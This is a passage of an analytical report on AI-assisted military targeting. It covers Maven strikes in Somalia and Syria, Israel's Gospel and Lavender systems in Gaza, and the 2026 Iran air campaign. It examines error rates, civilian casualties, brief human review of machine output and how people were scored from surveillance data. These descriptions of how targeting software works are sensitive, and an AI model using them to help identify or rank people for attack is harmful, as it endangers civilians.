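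Shabibi's "before" period therefore includes about nine months under the looser rules. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* describes an earlier change in the same period, when the Obama administration in 2016 allowed air strikes to protect American and African troops. Using Airwars data, it counts 19 strikes that year. If that count still stands, most of the 64 strikes in the "before" period came in 2017, so the surge had begun before the software arrived.

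Presidential policy also explains the number of strikes in later years far better than software does. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing the Guardian, gives 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 in Biden's four years and 190 since Trump returned to office. The American military adopted Maven much more widely under Biden, yet strikes in Somalia fell by about three-quarters. These figures don't show whether Maven made each strike more or less dangerous.

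A strike on 1 April 2018 shows how human observers could fail under the new rules. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam accepted a lift in a pickup truck. A special operations task force watched live video of everyone who got in and recorded the movements of each "adult male", but mistook the woman and child for a man. American forces then destroyed the truck. The Pentagon's inquiry described confusion and inexperience but found that the team had followed standard procedures. There is no public evidence that Maven was involved. Better software might have helped the team count the passengers, but the team would still have had to decide whether they were fighters.

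### How to separate Maven from the rules

Airwars' records would allow a rough test, because the rules changed in March 2017 and Maven arrived in December. If the share of strikes harming civilians jumped in the spring and then stayed level, the rule change would be the more likely cause. A jump only after December would make Maven a more likely cause. But there were probably only a few dozen strikes in those nine months, so two or three incidents could change the result.

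A better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, in the same months and against similar targets. If some bases received the software earlier than others, researchers could also compare how much civilian harm changed at each. In a hypothetical example, looser rules raise the share of strikes that harm civilians from 10 to 20 percent at bases without Maven, but only to 16 percent at bases that received it. A before-and-after count at the Maven bases would make the software appear to increase harm, even though it prevented civilian harm in four of every 100 strikes.

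A lower rate of harm per strike could still mean more total harm if Maven increased the number of strikes, so researchers would also need to compare the number of strikes. Shabibi notes that the increase in strikes in Somalia is consistent with Maven's goals of finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle.

A better test would require knowing which strikes used Maven. The military classifies that information, so only it could run the test. Even then, the results would apply mainly to early object recognition, because Palantir's platform came later.

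### The van at Barisha

Manson's book identifies one strike in which Maven played a part. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance focused on the compound. According to Shabibi's account of the book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

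Three men were in the van. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. Barakat Ahmad Barakat survived but lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm. He says that they had been working at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home through Barisha, unaware of the raid.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the attack from a redacted Pentagon report. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where they had fought combatants moments before. It turned towards the compound, with American ground troops about 344 metres ahead. The troops watched it drive 165 metres and did nothing to turn it back. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept moving. NPR calculates that at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had two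 or three seconds to react on an unlit road. When the men fled the van, American forces fired at them again.

The Pentagon concluded that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning fire. Its evidence was thin:

- Officials had first said that the van fired on American helicopters, but a 2020 email acknowledged that there had been no shooting from it.
- A pilot thought a secondary explosion showed that weapons were on board. The Pentagon's report could not establish what had exploded.
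- The report's analyst recommended a top-secret annex on why the military considered the men combatants, if intelligence supported that. Central Command later found no record that anyone had produced one.

The military questioned whether NPR's sources were truthful but apparently never contacted Barakat. The Zomia Center, an advocacy group, has receipts showing that he had been taking olives to a press in the days before. Central Command called the claims of civilian casualties "not credible" and ordered no formal investigation. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting, but according to Shabibi it never released the results.

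Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but troops made the fatal error of judging the people inside it to be hostile. They made that judgement in the dark within about a minute. They had reason to hurry, because at 15 miles an hour the van would have reached the ground troops in less than half a minute. Larry Lewis of CNA told NPR that the incident looked like misidentification.

Earlier detection could have protected the men if the troops had used the extra seconds to warn them from farther away. It could also have led to their deaths, since without Maven the troops might not have noticed the van at all. Or they might have noticed it later, when it was closer, and fired with even less warning. Nobody has published how much time the software gave the troops, so it is impossible to say which is most likely.

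### Twenty people in place of 2,000

In 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to build a faster targeting process around Maven. According to the U.S. Department of War, the first was a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement. General John Cogbill of the corps told a 2024 conference that soldiers took surveillance of a broad area, used AI to identify potential targets in it, and sent those targets digitally to a unit that could fire (MeriTalk, 2024). *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how soldiers and technology companies developed Maven Smart System through these exercises.

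The exercises are best known for a staffing comparison between a cell of about 20 people and one of 2,000 in 2003. CSIS praised the comparison, and CSET repeated it in 2026. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Vice Admiral Whitworth, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, went further and claimed that the small team had outperformed the targeting cell behind the invasion of Iraq.

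Both statements give the size of the teams but not how many targets each team processed, how many of those were wrong, or how many civilians the strikes would have harmed. The comparison is good evidence that the new process needs far less labour, but it cannot show that the smaller team checked targets equally well.

Automating data gathering alone would not explain a hundredfold cut in labour. Suppose the 2003 team spent 50 hours of work on each target. Drew Cukor roughly estimates that 97 percent of that work was gathering data, which would leave 90 minutes for analysis. A team a hundred times smaller, with the same output and working hours, would have 30 minutes per target for gathering and analysis combined. The new team must therefore also have cut analysis time by at least two-thirds, unless Cukor's estimate is wrong or the old team was inefficient in other ways. The platform may make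 analysis quicker without making it worse, but the Army would need to count errors to show that.

An exercise is a good place to count mistaken target nominations, because the organisers can know which vehicles are real targets. They could include civilian vehicles, record how many the team nominates, and repeat the test with less time or fewer staff. An exercise cannot easily reproduce a city where people have fled from one district to another since the last images were taken.

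### How well Maven recognised objects

Published accuracy figures for Maven vary enormously with the conditions.

| Date and conditions | Maven's accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017, a week into combat trials: people, vehicles and types of building | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| First-generation models, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Manson's book, as summarised by Bot Mutiny |
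| Tests with the XVIII Airborne Corps: objects in general | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Press reports from 2024 |
| Desert such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape | Can fall below 30% | Airwars |

The tests differed, so the rows do not show a trend over time. The very low figures for early models may not apply to Somalia. The developers had trained Maven on footage from there, so it could have been one of the places where Maven worked best.

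"Accuracy" can also mean either the share of real trucks that software finds or the share of its truck labels that are correct. Software that finds 60 of 100 trucks may also have labelled any number of rocks or buses as trucks. Missed trucks mainly hurt the force looking for them, while false labels can endanger civilians. A low accuracy score could therefore mean wasted surveillance, dangerous target lists or both.

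Software that is less accurate than people can still find more targets because it can search more video. Suppose there are 100 videos, each showing one enemy truck, and analysts have time to watch ten. If they identify 84 percent of the trucks they see, they find about eight. Software that searches all 100 videos and identifies 60 percent finds 60, but the analysts then have to check those 60 correct labels and an unknown number of false ones. Even identifying every truck correctly would not establish whether a truck belongs to fighters or farmers, which was the question at Barisha.

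### The strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. Airwars reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps was responsible for the strikes. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify where there might be threats. This was the first time the US military had publicly linked specific strikes to Maven. Moore said the benefit of algorithms was speed.

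One strike in Iraq hit a parked car a few metres from Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, and killed him. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI "at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore described.

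The two answers are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, the military may be unable, even in secret, to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. Its casualty inquiries would not make this possible. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of them and reports that they have not examined the technology used to select the target.

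## Israeli target generation in Gaza

People who used AI targeting software during the war in Gaza, unlike in Somalia, have described how they worked with it. On 7 October 2023, armed groups led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 240 captive. Israel responded with an intense bombing campaign and later a ground invasion. Much of what the public knows about the software comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli online publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of what these officers said.

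### Buildings, people and phones

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures for attack. It runs on hundreds of predictive algorithms, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine, reports that the system's recommendations include the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

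Lavender instead scores people from 1 to 100. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six intelligence officers, describes how officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. Other programs, including "Where's Daddy?", tracked these potential targets and alerted an officer when one entered the family home.

Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not document when or where the military used any of these systems. It also examined a live map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each by how many residents had left. The map drew on the locations of more than a million phones, and officers told journalists that it helped them decide what to do in each block and which weapons to use.

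Each system can fail differently. The Gospel can propose a building that has no military use, and Lavender can mark a civilian whose data resemble a militant's. "Where's Daddy?" can report that a man is at home when his brother is there with the phone. The map can show a block as empty when the people in it can't charge their phones. An error can also carry over from one system to the next. If Lavender marks a civilian and the tracking software then locates him correctly, the accurate location may make an officer more confident about striking him.

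### What surveillance data can show

In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a tool "for finding new terrorists" that his unit had first used in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the software data on people they believe to be militants and on a much larger group whose status is unconfirmed. The software finds what the supposed militants have in common and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Because the data includes no confirmed civilians, the software may have trouble distinguishing a militant from a civilian with similar contacts and habits.

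A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who then commanded Unit 8200, gives examples of what might raise a person's score, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and often changing address. Frequent moves might suggest in peacetime that someone is hiding, but within two months the war had displaced some 1.7 million of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people, and many had lost or swapped phones. Software that had learned its patterns before the war could have raised the scores of much of the population unless its developers corrected for this, and it is unclear whether they did.

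The examples the software learned from may also have been mislabelled. A source who worked with Lavender's developers told +972 Magazine that the "Hamas operatives" in those examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the software learns that a rescue worker's pattern of calls is typical of a militant, it will tend to mark other rescue workers as militants. Officers also recalled the software marking police, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name and nickname as a militant.

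Other software helped the army read and identify this material. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* describes facial recognition that matched blurry images to names, and an Arabic language model that analysed text messages and social media posts. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, but an internal audit found that one system could not distinguish this from ordinary talk about fruit, according to The Jerusalem Post.

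Estimates of how many civilians were nearby also depended on phones. Human Rights Watch argues that locating phones by their connections to cell towers is too imprecise for this purpose, especially after Gaza lost most of its electricity. In May 2024 it found what looked like operational data in the code of the army's public evacuation website, apparently left by mistake. Its population figures for the 620 blocks matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the army used the figures, but an old census would poorly reflect where people were living after families had moved in with relatives or into schools.

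### Testimony and denials

The table lists the officers' main claims beside the IDF's answers, which come from its statements to +972 Magazine and a longer statement to the Guardian.

| What officers told +972 Magazine | What the IDF answered |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | There is no such kill list; the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence |
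| An officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each marked person | Directives require an analyst to examine each target independently |
| The army accepted that about 10% of the marks were errors | It does not use AI that identifies militants or predicts who is one |
| Officers could kill 15 or 20 civilians to reach one junior militant | Commanders assess every strike individually, not by category |
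| The army chose to bomb marked men at home, usually at night | It rejects the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |
| Junior militants got cheaper, unguided bombs | Staff choose a suitable weapon for each target, and most munitions are guided |

The six officers had all used AI targeting in this war, but outsiders cannot check their accounts, as Fortune (2024) noted. The Guardian's story, published at the same time, does not independently confirm them because it used the same six interviews, which +972 Magazine had shared with the newspaper (The Washington Times, 2024).

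The army's statement has weaknesses too. Its denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 talk, although that talk also stressed that people make the final decisions. Most of the statement describes what directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. An Israeli intelligence official told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and the officers say they did. The two sides disagree about how much checking came before the sign-off. The Jerusalem Post, again summarising the Washington Post, reports that senior Israeli commanders also debated whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny.

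The figure of 20 seconds comes from a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B., and it covers only his check of the target's identity. A separate check of the expected civilian harm followed. To check identity, B. listened to a recording to hear whether the person Lavender had marked was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He thought he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The recording could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but B. said that most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man.

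The army could probably have checked each name for longer if it had been willing to begin more slowly. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, has said that its targeting division employs hundreds of people. Working ten hours a day, 100 analysts could have spent an hour on each name and finished in 37 days. A full day on each name would have taken them more than a year, so the old, painstaking method was impractical for a list this long.

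Two of the officers defended the short checks. One thought it wasteful to spend an analyst's time on a junior militant during a war, and accepted that some people would die by mistake. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving officer may indeed judge badly, but people still decided how high a score had to be, and the software's lack of emotion could not protect civilians from that decision. B. recalled that on days when targets ran short, they attacked people with lower scores while their superiors shouted for more targets.

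### What a 10 percent error rate means

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged 90 percent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's marks without examining the underlying intelligence.

A 10 percent error rate applied to 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people with no such affiliation. If the sample behind that rate contained 300 names, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

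There are other reasons to doubt that 10 percent applies to the whole list. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed with the score required to count as suspicious. A lower cut-off adds people whom the software is less sure about, so the error rate usually rises. The measured rate also depends on how the checkers defined a Hamas operative. If they used the developers' loose definition, they would have counted some civil defence workers as correct identifications. "Affiliated with Hamas" is too broad a category under international humanitarian law, which treats members of the armed wing as lawful targets but not most civilian employees of a Hamas-run ministry.

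Nor does the error rate show what share of deaths were wrongful. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, and some strikes hit homes when the marked man was out. Those that found him in often killed other people as well. One officer, A., gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such homes, Lavender is wrong about ten of the marked men, and everyone inside dies:

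- The strikes kill 1,100 people, of whom 90 are militants and 1,010 are civilians. Civilians make up 92 percent of the dead, although the software is right 90 percent of the time.
- If reviewers catch all ten errors and cancel those strikes, 110 fewer civilians die. The other 90 strikes still kill 900 civilians, or 91 percent of the dead.

Whether those 900 deaths are lawful depends on proportionality, which the accuracy of the software cannot settle.

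### The rise in targets

Kochavi gave the best-known figures on speed in an interview published in 2023. He said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new system produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021. That is 730 times the earlier rate.

The number of targets the army attacked rose much less. The rates below come from the totals in +972 Magazine's 2023 investigation.

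| Israeli campaign in Gaza | Length in days | Targets attacked | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 5 days | 5 | 2,687 | 537 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The Israeli army struck targets two to four times as fast in the first five weeks of the 2023 war as in earlier campaigns. It had struck thousands of targets in 2008 and 2014 without AI target-generation software. Even if it sometimes created only 50 targets a year, it must therefore have had other ways of finding them, such as building up files before a war and using reports from troops during one.

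The Israeli military lacked enough targets for a long campaign. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had run out of militarily valuable targets after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute says in Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that the army then built a bank of tens of thousands of targets for the next war. When this bank began to run low, the Gospel quickly generated hundreds more, which kept up the pace of strikes, according to Ynet's summary of the Post investigation.

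The timing suggests Lavender does not explain the fastest bombing. The highest daily rate came in the first five days, more than a week before the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's marks automatically. AI may still have contributed by filling the target bank beforehand, since the army had set up its AI-based targeting division in 2019. The officers' accounts conflict on timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended because the army wanted to save bombs. Another said it took a few weeks before tens of thousands of marked people went into the tracking software.

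Looser definitions of a target also made the list longer, and an army that uses them can find thousands of targets without AI. Of the first 2,687 targets, the army classed 1,329 as "power targets", a category that includes high-rise blocks, banks and government offices. Officers who had worked on such targets said the aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said each attack had a legitimate military target. A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that every building in Gaza had some connection to Hamas, so the army could always find a pretext for an attack.

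The army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, but after 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, an estimated 30,000 people. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members, and B. said this was why the army needed Lavender. The software made it possible to produce the tens of thousands of names that the order required.

### How many of the dead were civilians

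By the ceasefire of late November 2023, officials in Gaza had counted 14,800 deaths, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women. The Gaza Health Ministry's total reached 53,000 by May 2025 and about 62,000 by August. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters. It is part of the Hamas government, but Israeli military intelligence reportedly considers its totals reliable. Recent studies suggest the totals may be too low by tens of thousands.

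The best evidence on the civilian share of deaths comes from a classified Israeli database. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported its contents in August 2025. The database lists 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. The reporters subtracted these 8,900 from a total of 53,000 deaths and treated the rest as civilians.

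Israeli officials had claimed much higher numbers of dead militants. The next table shows what the civilian share of deaths would be if each number is right. All the shares use the May 2025 toll of 53,000, although some of the official claims date from months earlier.

| Source of the figure | Militants killed | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| Database, certain deaths only | 7,330 | 86% |
| Database, certain and probable | 8,900 | 83% |
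| Southern Command, late 2024 | 17,000 | 68% |
| Departing army chief, January 2025 | 20,000 | 62% |
| Military sources, June 2025 | 23,000 | 57% |
| Needed for one civilian per militant | 26,500 | 50% |

The claim of "at least" 83 percent is too strong. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the database leaves out militants nobody could identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. The calculation counts all of them as civilians. But the true share could be higher if the Health Ministry has missed many deaths and most of those were civilians.

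The official claims look even weaker. A security official said the early figures rested largely on field commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead that way, but an officer who served in it said all but two had been unarmed. The army first gave a statement that did not dispute the database figures, then three weeks later called them incorrect without explaining why. Israel Hayom's *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (2025) also criticizes the calculation, but a year earlier the newspaper reported that members of a parliamentary committee thought the army had inflated its count of dead militants.

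Even the highest claim in the table leaves civilians as a majority of the dead. But these totals cover the whole war, including shelling and shootings by ground troops, so they cannot show what share of the people killed in AI-assisted strikes were civilians.

### Separating software from the rules

According to UN data, at least 312 families had each lost ten or more members by 11 November 2023, compared with 20 in the whole of the 2014 war. The army had attacked about 2.4 to 2.8 times as many targets as in 2014. If the number of such families had risen in proportion, it would have been about 48 to 57. It was roughly six times that, so an attack on an average target was far more likely to kill many members of one family than in 2014. The comparison is crude, because one family can lose members in several attacks and the army may have changed how it counts targets. Still, a gap of this size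 suggests that the army had changed how it attacked as well as how often.

The limit on civilian deaths is one likely reason. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials. The previous limit was ten, and for some targets the army now permitted harm to more than 100 civilians, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*. The army told the Times that it had changed its rules but continued to follow the law, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. This evidence supports what six officers told +972 Magazine about the limits, and it comes from far more people.

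American forces fighting Islamic State were much stricter. General Peter Gersten, who helped run that campaign, said that low-level commanders could typically approve only strikes expected to kill no civilians, and that a strike expected to kill 15 needed special permission from the head of Central Command. Israel had also once been more cautious. In 2002 it killed the head of Hamas's military wing with a one-ton bomb that also killed his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. The strike caused an outcry in Israel. The next year the air force used a quarter-ton bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders to spare the neighbours, and the leaders escaped.

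B. recalled that the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five after the first week, making many attacks impossible when a whole family was home, and then rose again. The same software produced the names throughout. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a post about the Times investigation, mentions 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

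Bombing homes kills a high share of civilians with or without AI. An Associated Press investigation of air strikes on family homes in the 2014 war found that about 89 percent of the people killed were unarmed residents. Israel had not yet set up its AI targeting division. But it may have needed AI to strike homes on the scale it did in 2023, because officers would have struggled to track thousands of men by hand. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

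Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, destroying the whole house, because guided bombs were expensive and in short supply. American intelligence estimated in December 2023 that 45 percent of the munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided. That leaves 55 percent guided, which is a majority but not the "clear majority" the army describes. Commanders stopped "roof knocking", a small first strike to warn residents, wherever they believed an enemy was present. On 25 October 2023 bombs brought down the 12-storey Al-Taj building in Gaza City without warning and buried about 120 people, according to residents.

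Gaza is crowded, and Hamas places fighters and tunnels among civilians, as both the Israeli army and its anonymous critics say. These conditions make almost any bombing there deadlier. They also existed in 2014, so they explain little of the difference between the wars unless they worsened. Crowding probably did worsen, because Israel told 1.1 million people to leave the north and many moved into buildings further south that were already full.

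Software probably multiplied the effect of these decisions. The Arab Reform Initiative, a research organisation, argues that AI sped up existing failures in Israeli targeting and made them look data-driven, but did not cause them. The evidence on limits and homes fits this view. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also warns that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

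The IDF disagrees, and told the Washington Post that its tools have, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". This could be true of an average strike compared with one that used the same rules and worse intelligence, but the IDF has published no data to show it. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel security institute in Washington, made the familiar argument to the newspaper that faster targeting shortens wars. The war in Gaza was still going on after 22 months. By May 2025 the IDF had killed fewer than one in five of the militants in its own database, and American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 more.

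### Evidence that could tell the causes apart

Researchers could answer much of this with Israel's strike records. For each strike, a useful record would show which system or person proposed the target, the target's Lavender score if it was a person, how long reviewers spent on it, the limit on civilian casualties in force, the weapon, how many civilians the army expected to harm, and who died.

Investigators could then compare days when the limit for junior militants was five with days when it was 15. If deaths per strike rose and fell with the limit while the software and the checks stayed the same, the limit would be the main cause. They could measure the effect of hurried checks by comparing errors before and after the army let officers adopt Lavender's marks automatically, using only strikes with the same limit and type of target. Comparing homes that the Gospel proposed with homes that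 analysts found by hand would test whether the software chose worse targets. These comparisons would not fully show how many strikes the army would have carried out without AI, but records of days when it ran short of targets would help.

The army could have independent reviewers check Lavender's accuracy by looking for its 37,000 names in the army's database of 47,653 militants, which reportedly rests on the armed groups' own internal documents. The reported accuracy of about 90 percent would look plausible if they found 33,000 of the names and badly inflated if they found only 20,000, although some of the missing people might be militants who never appeared in the documents.

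## The pace of the US air campaign in Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel bombed Iran from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 7 April. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The American-led coalition against Islamic State would have needed about two months to strike that many at its average rate in the first six months of that war. American staff used Maven Smart System to help choose targets in Iran, and many commentators credit the software with the pace. But the staff also had a target list that US Central Command (CENTCOM) had kept for years, so it is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI.

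### Who counted the targets

CENTCOM ran the American campaign and also counted the targets. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced the first day's figure at a press briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Several later totals come from editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and others from press reports of its announcements, such as Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026). The last column of the table gives the average number of targets added per day since the previous total.

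| Day of the war | American total | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 February) | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | Over 2,000 | 333 |
| 10 | Over 5,000 | 500 |
| 13 | About 6,000 | 333 |
| 22 (21 March) | 8,000 | 222 |
| 29 | Over 11,000 | 429 |
| 33 | Over 12,300 | 325 |
| 38 (6 April) | Over 13,000 | 140 |

The totals are round numbers, mostly minimums, so the daily averages are rough, and the last average could easily be twice as high. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the pace after the tenth day at 300 to 500 targets a day. CENTCOM's totals imply a slightly lower pace for the next 12 days, about 250 a day, and a higher one in late March. The average over all 38 days was about 340 a day.

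These totals leave out Israel's targets. Israel said it struck 500 on the first day, while CSIS puts the number at more than 750. American officials said the two countries together had struck over 15,000 targets by day 14. CENTCOM had counted about 6,000 of its own by day 13, so Israel probably struck more than half of the combined total.

According to Hilotin's *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, the American target figures cover individual missile batteries, radars, bunkers and launchers as well as whole installations. A base with one radar, one command post and six launchers might therefore count as one target or as eight. Airwars warns in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) against confusing targets with strikes or bombs, because one strike may involve several bombs and one target may take several strikes. Nobody outside the two militaries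 has checked their totals.

### Comparison with earlier air campaigns

Targets per day is the closest thing to a common measure across air wars, although each military decides what to count. The rates below are calculated from Airwars, CSIS and CENTCOM totals, except the figures for Gaza, which come from +972 Magazine's investigation.

| Campaign | Attacker | Period | Targets | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
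| Lebanon, 2024 | Israel | First day | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Iran, 2026 | US and Israel | First 14 days | Over 15,000 | About 1,070 |
| Gaza, 2023 | Israel | First 35 days | 15,000 | 429 |
| Iran, 2026 | US alone | 38 days | Over 13,000 | About 340 |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Israel | About two months | 12,500 | About 200 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel | 12 days | 900 | 75 |
| Yemen, 2025 | US | 52 days | Over 1,000 | About 20 |
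| Islamic State, from 2014 | US-led coalition | First six months | Just over 3,000 | About 17 |

Airwars concluded after the first week that the United States and Israel were hitting more targets a day than in any other campaign in recent decades. This holds for their combined daily average, but Israel alone had hit about as many targets on its first day in Lebanon as the two countries together hit on the first day in Iran. Over the whole campaign, the United States struck at a slower pace than Israel did in Gaza in 2023, but about 17 times as fast as it had in Yemen in 2025.

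Better weapons explain part of the gap with older wars. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, cites an estimate by The Economist that American forces flew roughly 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day of serious fighting in 1991. Airwars says that the 1991 campaign opened with strikes on 150 separate targets, or about nine sorties per target. By 1 April 2026, CENTCOM had counted 13,000 combat flights over Iran and 12,300 targets, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026), or about one flight per target. Guided bombs, which let one aircraft hit several targets per flight, probably account for much of that change, and a finer way of counting targets may account for some of it.

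### Maven's claimed capacity

Maven can process far more targets than American forces struck. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an old limit of about 100. These numbers fit the unnamed official's estimate of a tenfold gain followed by a fivefold one, but that estimate also comes from Manson's book, so it is not independent confirmation.

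Neither Manson's summary nor CSIS defines "process". It could mean marking an object on a map, or taking it through validation, weapon choice and approval. The old limit of 100 probably refers to how many new targets a staff could prepare in a day. It can hardly refer to strikes, because American forces hit more targets than that at the start of the 1991 war.

At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed all 13,000 American targets in less than three days. The campaign took 38 days, so something other than the software's capacity must have limited the pace for most of it. CSIS points out that aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. It also thinks that planners used up their original list, after which somebody had to identify each new target, validate it and work out how to attack it. If that is right, human work on targets still took a noticeable amount of time.

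AI's speed probably mattered most for targets that nobody could have prepared before the war. According to Free Press Journal, Caine said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic and that American forces "immediately addressed" them. Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* cites the missile expert Fabian Hoffmann, who thinks image recognition may help find missile launchers in drone footage.

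Four thousand dynamic targets in 38 days is about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes around the clock. If ten teams had shared them evenly, each would have had more than two hours per target, compared with less than half an hour if there were only two teams. CENTCOM has not published the number of teams or how long they took, and the targets surely came in bursts. A launcher about to fire would have left little time however many people were available.

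### What officials said and what others inferred

In a video that CENTCOM released on 11 March, Admiral Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. He also claimed that AI tools could reduce hours or days to seconds but, as Chatham House noted, he did not name the tools.

Cooper did not say how long anyone looks at each target, or whether commanders approve targets one at a time or hundreds at a time. The figure of seconds can apply to only part of the work, because the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions was still in use in July 2026, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

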